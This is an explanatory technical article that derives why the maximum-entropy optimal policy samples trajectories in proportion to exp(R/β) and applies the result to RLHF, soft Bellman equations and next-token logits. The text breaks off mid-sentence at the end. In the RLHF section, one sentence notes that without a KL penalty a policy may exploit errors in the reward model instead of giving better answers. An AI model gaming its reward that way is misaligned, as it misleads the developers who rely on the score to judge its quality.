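# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning: why the optimal policy samples trajectories in proportion to exponentiated reward

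## Policies, trajectories and the two stages of RLHF

In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the highest expected reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness, so the best behaviour collects reward while keeping its choices varied. When every action has exactly one possible outcome, the optimal policy (the best rule for choosing actions) produces each complete course of action with probability proportional to exp(R/α), where R is the total reward for that course of action and α is the weight on the bonus.

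Text generation meets this condition because adding a given word to a given text always produces the same longer text. The result is therefore relevant to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models on people's judgements of their output. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible.

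### States, actions and trajectories

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the new state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The physics of the room determines the transitions from one state to the next.

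A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. "Heater on below 70°F, off otherwise" is a deterministic policy, since it puts probability 1 on a single action in every state. A policy that turned the heater on eight times out of ten in a cold room would be stochastic. A trajectory $\tau$ is a whole run of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$, and its probability is a product:

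$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\;\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\,p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\;\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\,p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\cdots \pi(a_{T-1} \mid s_{T-1})\,p(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. Each step contributes one factor from the policy and one from the environment. The total reward of the trajectory is $R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$. Many treatments shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a problem of known, finite length does not need one, and Lambert reports that RLHF implementations usually leave it out.

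The ordinary objective is to maximise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)]$. If the policy has access to the full state, some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) cite this as a standard fact in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. To see why, suppose that in some state the best expected total still obtainable is 5 after one action and 3 after another. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an expected total of 4, and any other mixture also gives a weighted average of 5 and 3, which cannot exceed 5. *Optimal feedback control under stepwise equilibration and partial observation* (2026) uses the same argument for a physics problem, with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. When two actions tie, choosing randomly between them does as well as choosing either one, but no better.

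Full access to the state matters here. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) describes a navigation task in which the agent senses only its immediate surroundings, so different places can look alike. Every deterministic policy without memory fails at this task.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options. For a policy in state $s$ it is

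$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

With natural logarithms, a 50–50 choice between two actions has entropy $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. A 90–10 choice has entropy 0.325, and a certain choice has entropy zero.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

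The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If $P$ is the 90–10 choice and $Q$ the fifty-fifty one, the divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.368$. In the other direction it is 0.511, so the order matters. The average is over samples from the first distribution, and the divergence is infinite if the first assigns any probability to something to which the second assigns zero probability. When a policy is trained to match a target distribution, the divergence from policy to target is called the reverse KL, and the divergence from target to policy is called the forward KL.

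Among a fixed number of options, a bonus for entropy amounts to a penalty on the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. In the example, the KL divergence of 0.368 is $0.693 - 0.325$, the entropy of the even choice minus the entropy of the 90–10 choice.

### The maximum-entropy objective

The maximum-entropy objective adds the policy's entropy, at every state it visits, to the reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

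The weight $\beta$ is the temperature. It is part of the training objective, unlike the sampling temperature, which users of a language model can adjust after training. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) write the temperature as $\alpha$ and point out that dividing the reward by $\alpha$ has the same effect as multiplying the entropy by $\alpha$. As the temperature goes to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary reinforcement learning objective.

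A single choice between two actions, with rewards 1 and 0.8, shows the effect of the entropy bonus. At $\beta = 1$, always taking the better action scores 1, while an even split scores $0.9 + 0.693 = 1.593$. At $\beta = 0.1$, always taking the better action still scores 1, but the even split scores only 0.969. An 88–12 split in favour of the better action scores about 1.013, more than either. Lowering the temperature $\beta$ makes the optimal policy, called the soft-optimal policy, choose the better action more often, though never with certainty. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) describes this pattern in general: the policy gives every action some probability, spreads out where several actions are about equally good, and concentrates where one is much better.

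A deterministic policy already earns the most reward, so a random one needs some other justification. Haarnoja and colleagues value the wider exploration during training, which they found sped up learning considerably. Eysenbach and Levine stress robustness. In one of their tests, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and they then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from ordinary training always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, whereas the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got round it. However, their analysis found robustness only at relatively large temperatures. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* also points out that many papers train a stochastic policy and then evaluate the deterministic version of it, as if the randomness were only a training aid. Language models, by contrast, normally sample their output, so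 users see samples from the distribution itself.

### Text generation as a tree

The terms above apply to a language model almost unchanged. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the policy as the language model, the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and an action as the choice of the next token. The transition appends that token to the text. A special end token finishes the trajectory, which consists of the prompt and its completion.

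The transitions are deterministic, so every environment factor in the trajectory's probability equals 1. What remains, for a given prompt $x$ and completion $y$, is the product of the next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose that after the prompt "The weather is", a model gives "very" a probability of 0.6, then gives "cold" a probability of 0.5, and then always stops. The completion "very cold" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Once the prompt is fixed, the policy is the only source of randomness.

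*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that the possible texts also form a tree. The prompt is the root, each token opens a branch, and each finished completion is a leaf. Exactly one path leads to each state, because the state is the sequence of tokens itself, whereas in chess different orders of moves can reach the same position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens, far too many to list.

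Since the state contains the whole text, the policy has all the information relevant to the next state, and the argument about deterministic optima applies. Under the ordinary objective, an optimal language model could always give the same highest-scoring completion to a given prompt.

*CPGD* (2025) describes the same process at two levels. In the token-level process, each token is an action. In the response-level process, the entire completion is a single action and the episode ends after one step. RLHF mixes the two. Rafailov and colleagues observe that the reward model scores a whole completion, so the score arrives only with the end token, while the training algorithm works token by token. A completion has the same probability in both versions, because that probability is the product of its token probabilities. Both versions, as described here, cover a single exchange. Once a user's reply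 or a tool's output enters the text, the model's action alone no longer determines the next state.

### The two stages

RLHF begins with a model that can already follow instructions. Developers usually obtain one by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model to imitate human-written answers. Papers disagree on whether this step is part of RLHF, so they number the stages differently. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) makes supervised fine-tuning Stage 1, the reward model Stage 2 and policy optimisation Stage 3. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) counts two stages, starting with the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a three-stage pipeline and calls it "two-stage RLHF" on the next page. From here on, Stage 1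 means fitting the reward model and Stage 2 means optimising the policy against it. Supervised fine-tuning comes before both.

Stage 1 turns human comparisons into a score. An annotator sees two completions of the same prompt and picks the better one. In an example Liu and colleagues give from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One completion is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers it. Such comparisons are much easier to collect than example answers written from scratch.

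The usual way to turn them into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$, gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

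where $y_w$ is the completion the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring completion a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The reward model $r$ is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, and training adjusts it to minimise the average of

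$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the comparisons. If the preferred completion leads by 1, the loss is 0.313. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.313. Minimising this loss is the same as choosing the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every completion of a prompt would change no prediction, so the comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a single underlying scale of quality. Swamy and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model for most of their analysis, but concede that this assumption is not reasonable when the data combine the judgements of many different people, as large datasets must.

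In Stage 2 the reward model replaces the environment's reward. The policy generates completions for a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards the completions that scored well. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method ChatGPT largely followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for policy optimisation. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

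The Stage 2 objective normally includes a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is imperfect, so without the penalty the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit errors in the scores instead of giving better answers.

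## The derivation over whole trajectories

The shortest derivation of the exponential formula treats a policy as a single probability distribution $q$ over complete trajectories from a fixed start. For a language model, the start is a prompt and the trajectories are the possible completions.

### From policies to distributions over trajectories

A next-token policy determines the probability of every completion, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. Conversely, any distribution over completions determines the next-token probabilities. The probability of a token given the text so far is the total probability of completions that begin with that text followed by the token, divided by the total probability of completions that begin with that text. For example, if completions beginning with A have a total probability of 0.8 and those beginning with AA have 0.6, the probability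 that another A follows the first is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to match next-token policies one to one with distributions that give every completion some probability. Searching over $q$ therefore finds the same optimum as searching over policies.

The entropy bonus carries over too. With deterministic transitions, $q(\tau)$ is just the product of the policy's own probabilities, so

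$$-\log q(\tau) = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Averaged over trajectories, the left side is the entropy of $q$. The right side is the expected sum of the policy's entropies at the states it visits, which is the bonus in the maximum-entropy objective. The objective becomes

$$J(q) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)R(\tau) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(q), \qquad \mathcal{H}(q) = -\sum_\tau q(\tau)\log q(\tau)$$

### The identity

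Put both terms under one sum and take out a factor of $\beta$:

$$J(q) = \beta\sum_\tau q(\tau)\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{\beta} - \log q(\tau)\right]$$

Now define the target distribution $p^*$ and its partition function $Z$:

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau}\exp(R(\tau)/\beta)$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(\tau)/\beta = \log p^*(\tau) + \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

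$$J(q) = \beta\sum_\tau q(\tau)\left[\log Z + \log p^*(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\right]$$

Since $\log Z$ is the same for every trajectory and the probabilities $q(\tau)$ add up to one, it comes out of the sum. What remains is a KL divergence:

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*)$$

The policy affects only the last term, and the KL divergence in it is zero if $q = p^*$ and positive otherwise. This fact, known as Gibbs' inequality, follows from $\log u \le u - 1$, which holds with equality only at $u = 1$:

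$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\log\frac{p^*(\tau)}{q(\tau)} \le \sum_\tau q(\tau)\left(\frac{p^*(\tau)}{q(\tau)} - 1\right) \le 1 - 1 = 0$$

The sums run over trajectories with nonzero probability under $q$. The objective $J(q)$ cannot exceed $\beta \log Z$, and equals it only when $q = p^*$. The optimal policy therefore produces each trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$.

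Çağatan and Akgün (2025) give this derivation for language models in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. Dymetman (2026) proves the corresponding identity for an objective with a reference policy in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) had already used a distribution normalised once over whole sequences of decisions to infer rewards from demonstrated behaviour in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

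The identity also gives the score of every suboptimal policy, which falls short of the optimal score by exactly $\beta$ times the reverse KL. One can ignore $Z$ when comparing two policies, because it contributes the same amount to both scores. This matters in practice because $Z$ has a term for every possible completion. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that one can fit $q$ without evaluating $Z$, and that the score of any $q$ then gives a lower bound on $Z$.

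### A check with Lagrange multipliers

Calculus gives the same answer. To maximise $J(q)$ while keeping the total probability at one, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $q(\tau)$ to zero:

$$R(\tau) - \beta\left(\log q(\tau) + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q(\tau) = \exp\!\left(\frac{R(\tau)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda - \beta}{\beta}\right)$$

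The second factor is the same for all trajectories, and the constraint forces it to equal $1/Z$. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) gives this proof with a reference policy, and the version here is the case where the reference is uniform. The solution is unique because the objective is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions always has a higher objective value than the weighted average of their values.

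The derivative also helps explain why probability is exponential in reward. Moving a little probability from one trajectory to another changes the objective in proportion to the difference in $R - \beta\log q$ between them. At the optimum no such move can help, so $R - \beta\log q$ must be equal on all trajectories. This means $\log q$ rises linearly with $R$, so $q$ rises exponentially. Every trajectory has positive probability at the optimum, because $-\log q$ grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero.

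### An example with four completions

Suppose a model's vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the model always writes a sequence of two tokens. Let the rewards be $\ln 6 \approx 1.792$ for AA, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for AB, and zero for BA and BB. At $\beta = 1$ the exponentiated rewards are 6, 2, 1 and 1, so $Z = 10$ and the optimal probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

The expected reward is $0.6 \ln 6 + 0.2 \ln 2 = 1.214$, and the entropy is 1.089. Their sum is 2.303, or $\ln 10$, as the identity requires. $R - \log q$ is also $\ln 10$ for every trajectory, since it is $\ln(6/0.6)$ for AA, $\ln(2/0.2)$ for AB and $\ln(1/0.1)$ for the other two.

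Other policies fall short of the optimum by the predicted amounts. A model that always writes AA gets the highest reward, 1.792, but has no entropy. Its shortfall is 0.511, which is $-\ln 0.6$, the KL divergence of its policy from the target. A model that writes all four completions equally often gets a reward of only 0.621 but has the maximum entropy, $\ln 4 = 1.386$. Its total of 2.007 is higher than that of the model that always writes AA, but still 0.295 below the optimum.

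### The effect of temperature

At $\beta = 0.5$ the formula squares the earlier weights of 6, 2, 1 and 1, giving 36, 4, 1 and 1, with $Z = 42$. At $\beta = 2$ it takes the square roots of the earlier weights. The optimal policies are as follows.

| $\beta$ | AA | AB | BA | BB | Expected reward | Entropy | $\beta \log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.792 | 0 | 1.792 |
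| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.095 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 1.602 | 0.534 | 1.869 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.214 | 1.089 | 2.303 |
| 2 | 0.418 | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.916 | 1.311 | 3.538 |
| → ∞ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.621 | 1.386 | no limit |

The ratio between any two probabilities depends only on the difference in reward:

$$\frac{p^*(\tau_1)}{p^*(\tau_2)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

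AA is three times as likely as AB at $\beta = 1$, nine times as likely at $\beta = 0.5$, and 1.73 times as likely at $\beta = 2$. BA and BB have equal rewards, so they are equally likely at every temperature.

As $\beta$ goes to zero, the ratio of the best trajectory's probability to that of any worse one grows without limit, so the best trajectory's probability approaches 1. The smaller the gap in reward, the smaller $\beta$ must be to make the best trajectory much more likely than the others. If one trajectory's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, it is only about 10% more likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

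When several trajectories tie for the highest reward, they share the probability equally as $\beta$ approaches zero. If AB also had reward $\ln 6$, then AA and AB would each have probability 0.429 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.486 at $\beta = 0.5$, approaching one half. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with $\beta$ set to exactly zero, does not favour an equal split over any other. Dymetman stresses this difference because ties are the normal case when an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. Infinitely many policies then maximise expected reward, but the objective with any positive $\beta$ has exactly one optimal policy.

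As $\beta$ grows, rewards matter less, and the optimal policy's distribution approaches a uniform distribution over complete trajectories. This may differ from choosing evenly at each step. If the first token can be A, which has three possible completions, or B, which has one, the uniform distribution over trajectories gives A a probability of 3/4 rather than 1/2.

The number of trajectories also has a large effect at ordinary temperatures. Suppose that one of the roughly $10^{470}$ 100-token completions counted earlier scores 10 and all the others score zero. At $\beta = 1$, the good completion has a weight of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, while the others have a combined weight of about $10^{470}$. The optimal policy would almost never produce the good completion, even though it is the most probable single one. For the policy to produce it half the time, its lead in reward would have to be about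 1,082 times $\beta$, so a lead of 10 would require a temperature below 0.01.

Long completions benefit in the same way, since they far outnumber short ones. Çağatan and Akgün observe that a model can increase its entropy bonus just by writing more, and in their experiments they divide the bonus by completion length. This prevents the bonus from growing automatically with length, but it also makes the effective temperature vary with length, so the optimal policy's probabilities are no longer proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$ with a single $\beta$.

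### Shifting and scaling the reward

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every trajectory multiplies every weight by $e^{c/\beta}$. It multiplies $Z$ by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change:

$$\frac{\exp((R(\tau)+c)/\beta)}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp((R(\tau')+c)/\beta)} = \frac{e^{c/\beta}\exp(R(\tau)/\beta)}{e^{c/\beta}Z} = p^*(\tau)$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every trajectory raises the optimal value by $c$ but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Çağatan and Akgün prove this with a separate constant for each prompt. This helps RLHF, because human comparisons of completions don't determine that constant. But the constant must be added once per trajectory. Adding $c$ to the reward at every step adds more to long trajectories than to short ones, which changes the target distribution unless all trajectories have the same length.

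Multiplying all rewards by a positive number $k$ has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. In the example, doubling the rewards at $\beta = 1$ gives weights of 36, 4, 1 and 1, the same as halving the temperature. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, leaves out the temperature and uses the scale of the rewards instead, so the optimal policy approaches that of ordinary reinforcement learning as the rewards are scaled up without limit.

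A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the scale of the reward. Çağatan and Akgün normalise their reward model's scores by a running mean and standard deviation. Subtracting a mean does not change the target, but dividing by a standard deviation changes the effective temperature.

Other transformations, such as cubing the reward, generally change the target even when they keep the trajectories in the same order. Under the ordinary objective, with deterministic transitions and a fixed start, the order alone determines which trajectory is best. The maximum-entropy objective also depends on how far apart the rewards are.

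### Conditions for the result

The formula requires a positive $\beta$ and a finite $Z$. Blondel and colleagues keep $Z$ finite by capping the length of a completion, so the sum has a finite number of terms, though that number grows exponentially with the maximum length. Without a cap, $Z$ is infinite if the rewards never fall below some fixed level, because it adds up infinitely many terms that don't shrink toward zero. No optimal policy then exists, because a policy can always improve its score by spreading its probability over more and longer texts. In Dymetman's version, each term is multiplied by the text's probability under the reference policy, so $Z$ is finite even for texts of unlimited length, as long as the reward is bounded above.

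Transitions must be deterministic so that the policy alone determines the probability of a trajectory. If they are random, the unconstrained optimal $q$ would generally change the environment's transition probabilities to favour good outcomes, as Dai and Du note, and no policy can do that.

The result also applies to one starting point at a time. A language model does not choose its prompts, so each prompt $x$ has its own target and its own partition function:

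$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

The distribution over completions must be normalised separately for each prompt, because the policy has no influence over which prompt arrives. Suppose that users send two prompts equally often, one with the rewards in the example and one whose four completions all score zero. At $\beta = 1$ their partition functions are 10 and 4, so a single distribution normalised over all prompts and completions would give the first prompt 71% of the probability instead of 50%. With separate normalisation, the optimal value over the whole set of prompts is the average of $\beta \log Z(x)$.

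Finally, the policy must be able to produce $p^*$. For text, the one-to-one match between policies and distributions guarantees this, as long as the policy can assign any next-token probabilities to any text. In a game where different orders of moves lead to the same position, a policy that depends only on the position and the number of moves left cannot produce every distribution over trajectories. It can still produce $p^*$, because under $p^*$ the probabilities of what happens next depend only on those two things. A neural network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent $p^*$ exactly. The identity still holds for every policy the network can represent, so the best of them is the one with the smallest reverse KL to $p^*$.

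## From trajectories to single steps: the soft Bellman equations

The target distribution assigns a probability to each whole completion, but a language model generates one token at a time. To sample from the target, the model needs next-token probabilities that reflect every completion that could follow. Backward induction finds these probabilities by solving for the last choice first and working back to the start.

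### Backward induction

Suppose that only one action remains. In that state $s$, the policy should maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

This is the objective for whole trajectories with single actions in their place, so it has the same solution. The best probabilities are proportional to $\exp(r(s,a)/\beta)$, and the best score is $\beta\log\sum_a \exp(r(s,a)/\beta)$, which is the soft value of the state, $V(s)$.

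One step earlier, an action earns its own reward and leads to a next state $s'$, from which the best achievable score is $V(s')$. The best way to continue from $s'$ does not depend on how likely the policy was to arrive there, so the solution for the later choice still holds. The action's reward plus $V(s')$ is its soft Q-value, which takes the place of the reward in the one-step problem:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$$

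$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$$

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

A finished trajectory has a soft value of zero. From there, we can apply the equations for $Q$ and $V$ backward to get the value of every earlier state. Levine derives the equations in the same backward order, with the temperature set to 1.

Researchers call these the soft Bellman equations. In the ordinary Bellman equations, the value of a state is its largest Q-value. The soft value is at least that large, and with $n$ actions it exceeds the largest Q-value by at most $\beta\log n$. The gap reaches this maximum when all the actions have the same Q-value, and it shrinks to zero as $\beta$ goes to zero.

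Substituting the equations into one another, down to the end of the trajectory, shows what a soft value measures:

$$\exp(V(s)/\beta) = \sum_{\text{continuations of } s} \exp(\text{remaining reward}/\beta)$$

The right-hand side is the partition function for the part of the tree below $s$. At $s_0$ it equals $Z$, so $V(s_0) = \beta\log Z$, which is the optimal score from the earlier derivation.

Because this is a sum, the number of continuations also affects each choice. Suppose one token leads to a single completion with reward 2, and another leads to ten completions with reward 0 each. At $\beta = 1$ their weights are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and 10, so the policy picks the second token 57.5% of the time, even though the best completion begins with the first.

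### Multiplying the steps together

Multiplying the policy's probabilities along a trajectory and replacing each $Q(s_t,a_t)$ with $r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1})$ gives

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\beta}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{R(\tau) + V(s_T) - V(s_0)}{\beta}\right)$$

Every intermediate soft value appears twice, with a plus sign when the trajectory enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the sum telescopes. The final soft value $V(s_T)$ is zero and $V(s_0)$ is $\beta\log Z$, so the step-by-step choices produce each trajectory with probability $\exp(R(\tau)/\beta)/Z$, which is exactly the target distribution.

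The rewards enter this product only through their total, so moving some of the reward from a late token to an earlier one changes the soft values in between but not the policy. The reward already collected doesn't affect the next choice either. As Blondel and colleagues explain, past reward multiplies the weight of every possible next token by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised.

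### The four completions again

In the earlier example, the completions AA, AB, BA and BB have rewards $\ln 6$, $\ln 2$, 0 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. Suppose the whole reward arrives with the second token. Then

$$V(\text{A}) = \ln(6 + 2) = \ln 8, \qquad V(\text{B}) = \ln(1 + 1) = \ln 2$$

The first token has no reward of its own, so these are also its soft Q-values. The soft value of the start is $\ln(8 + 2) = \ln 10$, and the policy chooses A first with probability $8/10 = 0.8$. After A, it chooses A again with probability $6/8 = 0.75$. After B, it chooses A or B with equal probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for AA, AB, BA and BB, matching the formula for whole trajectories.

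A common mistake is to exponentiate only the immediate reward and ignore what follows. Both first tokens have an immediate reward of zero, so a policy that makes this mistake chooses between them evenly. It then chooses the second token with the correct probabilities, so it produces the four completions with probabilities 0.375, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25. It writes B first half the time, even though completions that start with B earn little reward. Its score is $\ln 8 \approx 2.079$, compared with the optimal 2.303.

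The mistaken rule can give the right answer by luck. If a first A earned $\ln 4$ at once, and the second-token rewards after A fell to $\ln 1.5$ and $-\ln 2$, each completion's total would be unchanged. The soft value after either first token would then be $\ln 2$, so ignoring it would not change the first-token probabilities. In RLHF the reward model's score arrives only with the end token, so the rule would fail completely, choosing among all ordinary tokens at random.

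### Next-token logits as soft Q-values

The last layer of a language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, $\ell(s,a)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\ell(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\ell(s,a'))}$$

The soft-optimal policy has the same form, with $Q(s,a)/\beta$ in place of the logit. In a soft-optimal language model, therefore,

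$$\ell(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta} + c(s)$$

The shift $c(s)$ can be any number, as long as it is the same for every token that could follow $s$, because the softmax cancels it. In the example, first-token logits of $\ln 8$ and $\ln 2$ give the same probabilities as logits of $\ln 4$ and 0.

The correspondence also runs the other way. Any softmax language model defines a reward function if we set $\beta = 1$ and treat its logits as soft Q-values. The reward for an ordinary token is its logit minus the soft value of the next state, and the reward for the end token is its logit. Summed over a completion, these rewards equal $\log\pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$, the completion's log-probability plus a constant for the prompt.

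Every softmax model, even an untrained network with random weights, is thus soft-optimal for some reward. So the correspondence alone is not evidence that a model plans well or has a sensible objective. It is informative when the reward is specified independently of the policy, for example by a reward model, because it then determines the optimal policy's logits.

### Autoregressive and energy-based models

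Blondel and colleagues (December 2025, published at ICML 2026) present this correspondence as a one-to-one match between two kinds of model. An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, scores the possible next tokens and normalises at every step. An energy-based model scores whole completions and normalises once, as in the target distribution. The soft Bellman equations convert the token rewards of an energy-based model into the logits of an autoregressive model that assigns each completion the same probability as the energy-based model does. They derive the equations from the chain rule of probability alone, by repeatedly summing out the last token.

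Converting logits into rewards takes operations proportional to the vocabulary size times the length of the completion, but converting rewards into logits takes exponentially more operations as the length grows, because each soft value covers every possible continuation. The exact calculation is infeasible for a real language model, so training methods such as soft Q-learning and trajectory balance adjust a network until it approximately satisfies conditions of this kind.

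Blondel and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the logits. Let $q^*$ be the correct logits for some reward (at $\beta = 1$) and $q$ the logits of an actual network. For completions of at most $T$ tokens,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_q \,\|\, p^*) \le 2T\max_{s,a}\left|q^*(s,a) - q(s,a)\right|$$

and the same bound holds for the divergence in the other direction. To see why, suppose that no logit is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. The logarithm of the normalising sum is then wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ as well, so no token's log-probability is wrong by more than $2\varepsilon$, and the KL divergence at each step cannot exceed $2\varepsilon$. The divergence over whole completions is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, and there are at most $T$ steps.

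With 100 tokens and logit errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 2. This is very pessimistic, because the first-order effects of small errors cancel in the average. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, tightens the bound to $\varepsilon^2/2$ per token, or 0.005 for the same 100 tokens. Both bounds grow in proportion to length and depend on the largest error in any context, even one that the policy almost never reaches.

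Blondel and colleagues tested the match on models small enough for exact calculation. One setting had a vocabulary of eight tokens and sequences of length four (4,096 sequences), and another had four tokens and length eight (65,536). In each, they trained an energy-based transformer and an autoregressive one to fit the same distribution. The two models reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. When the researchers converted the energy-based model's scores with the soft Bellman equations, the results closely matched the autoregressive model's logits.

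The exception was data concentrated almost entirely on one sequence, where the distributions converged but the logits did not, because very different logits can all give a token a probability close to 1. The models all learned by imitating a known distribution, so the experiments do not test whether reinforcement learning would find the same logits.

Blondel and colleagues use this match to argue that a perfect next-token predictor must look ahead, because its logits include the soft values of everything that could follow. They are responding to researchers who argue that training a model to predict the next token makes it inherently short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues instead attribute planning failures to imperfect training or the limits of the network. They also show that a transformer can approximate the required logits as closely as desired, though their result needs internal representations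 that grow with the vocabulary.

An autoregressive model's logits must capture the immediate reward and also summarise all possible continuations, and the network has to compute both from the preceding text alone. An energy-based model can read the finished completion before scoring it. It is an open question how much harder this makes the autoregressive model's task.

### Many traces, one answer

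Under the target distribution, two completions with equal rewards are equally likely, but two answers with equal rewards may not be. A model that reasons before it answers can reach the same answer through many different texts, called reasoning traces. The probability of the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. If the reward depends only on the answer $z$, and $n(z)$ traces lead to it, then

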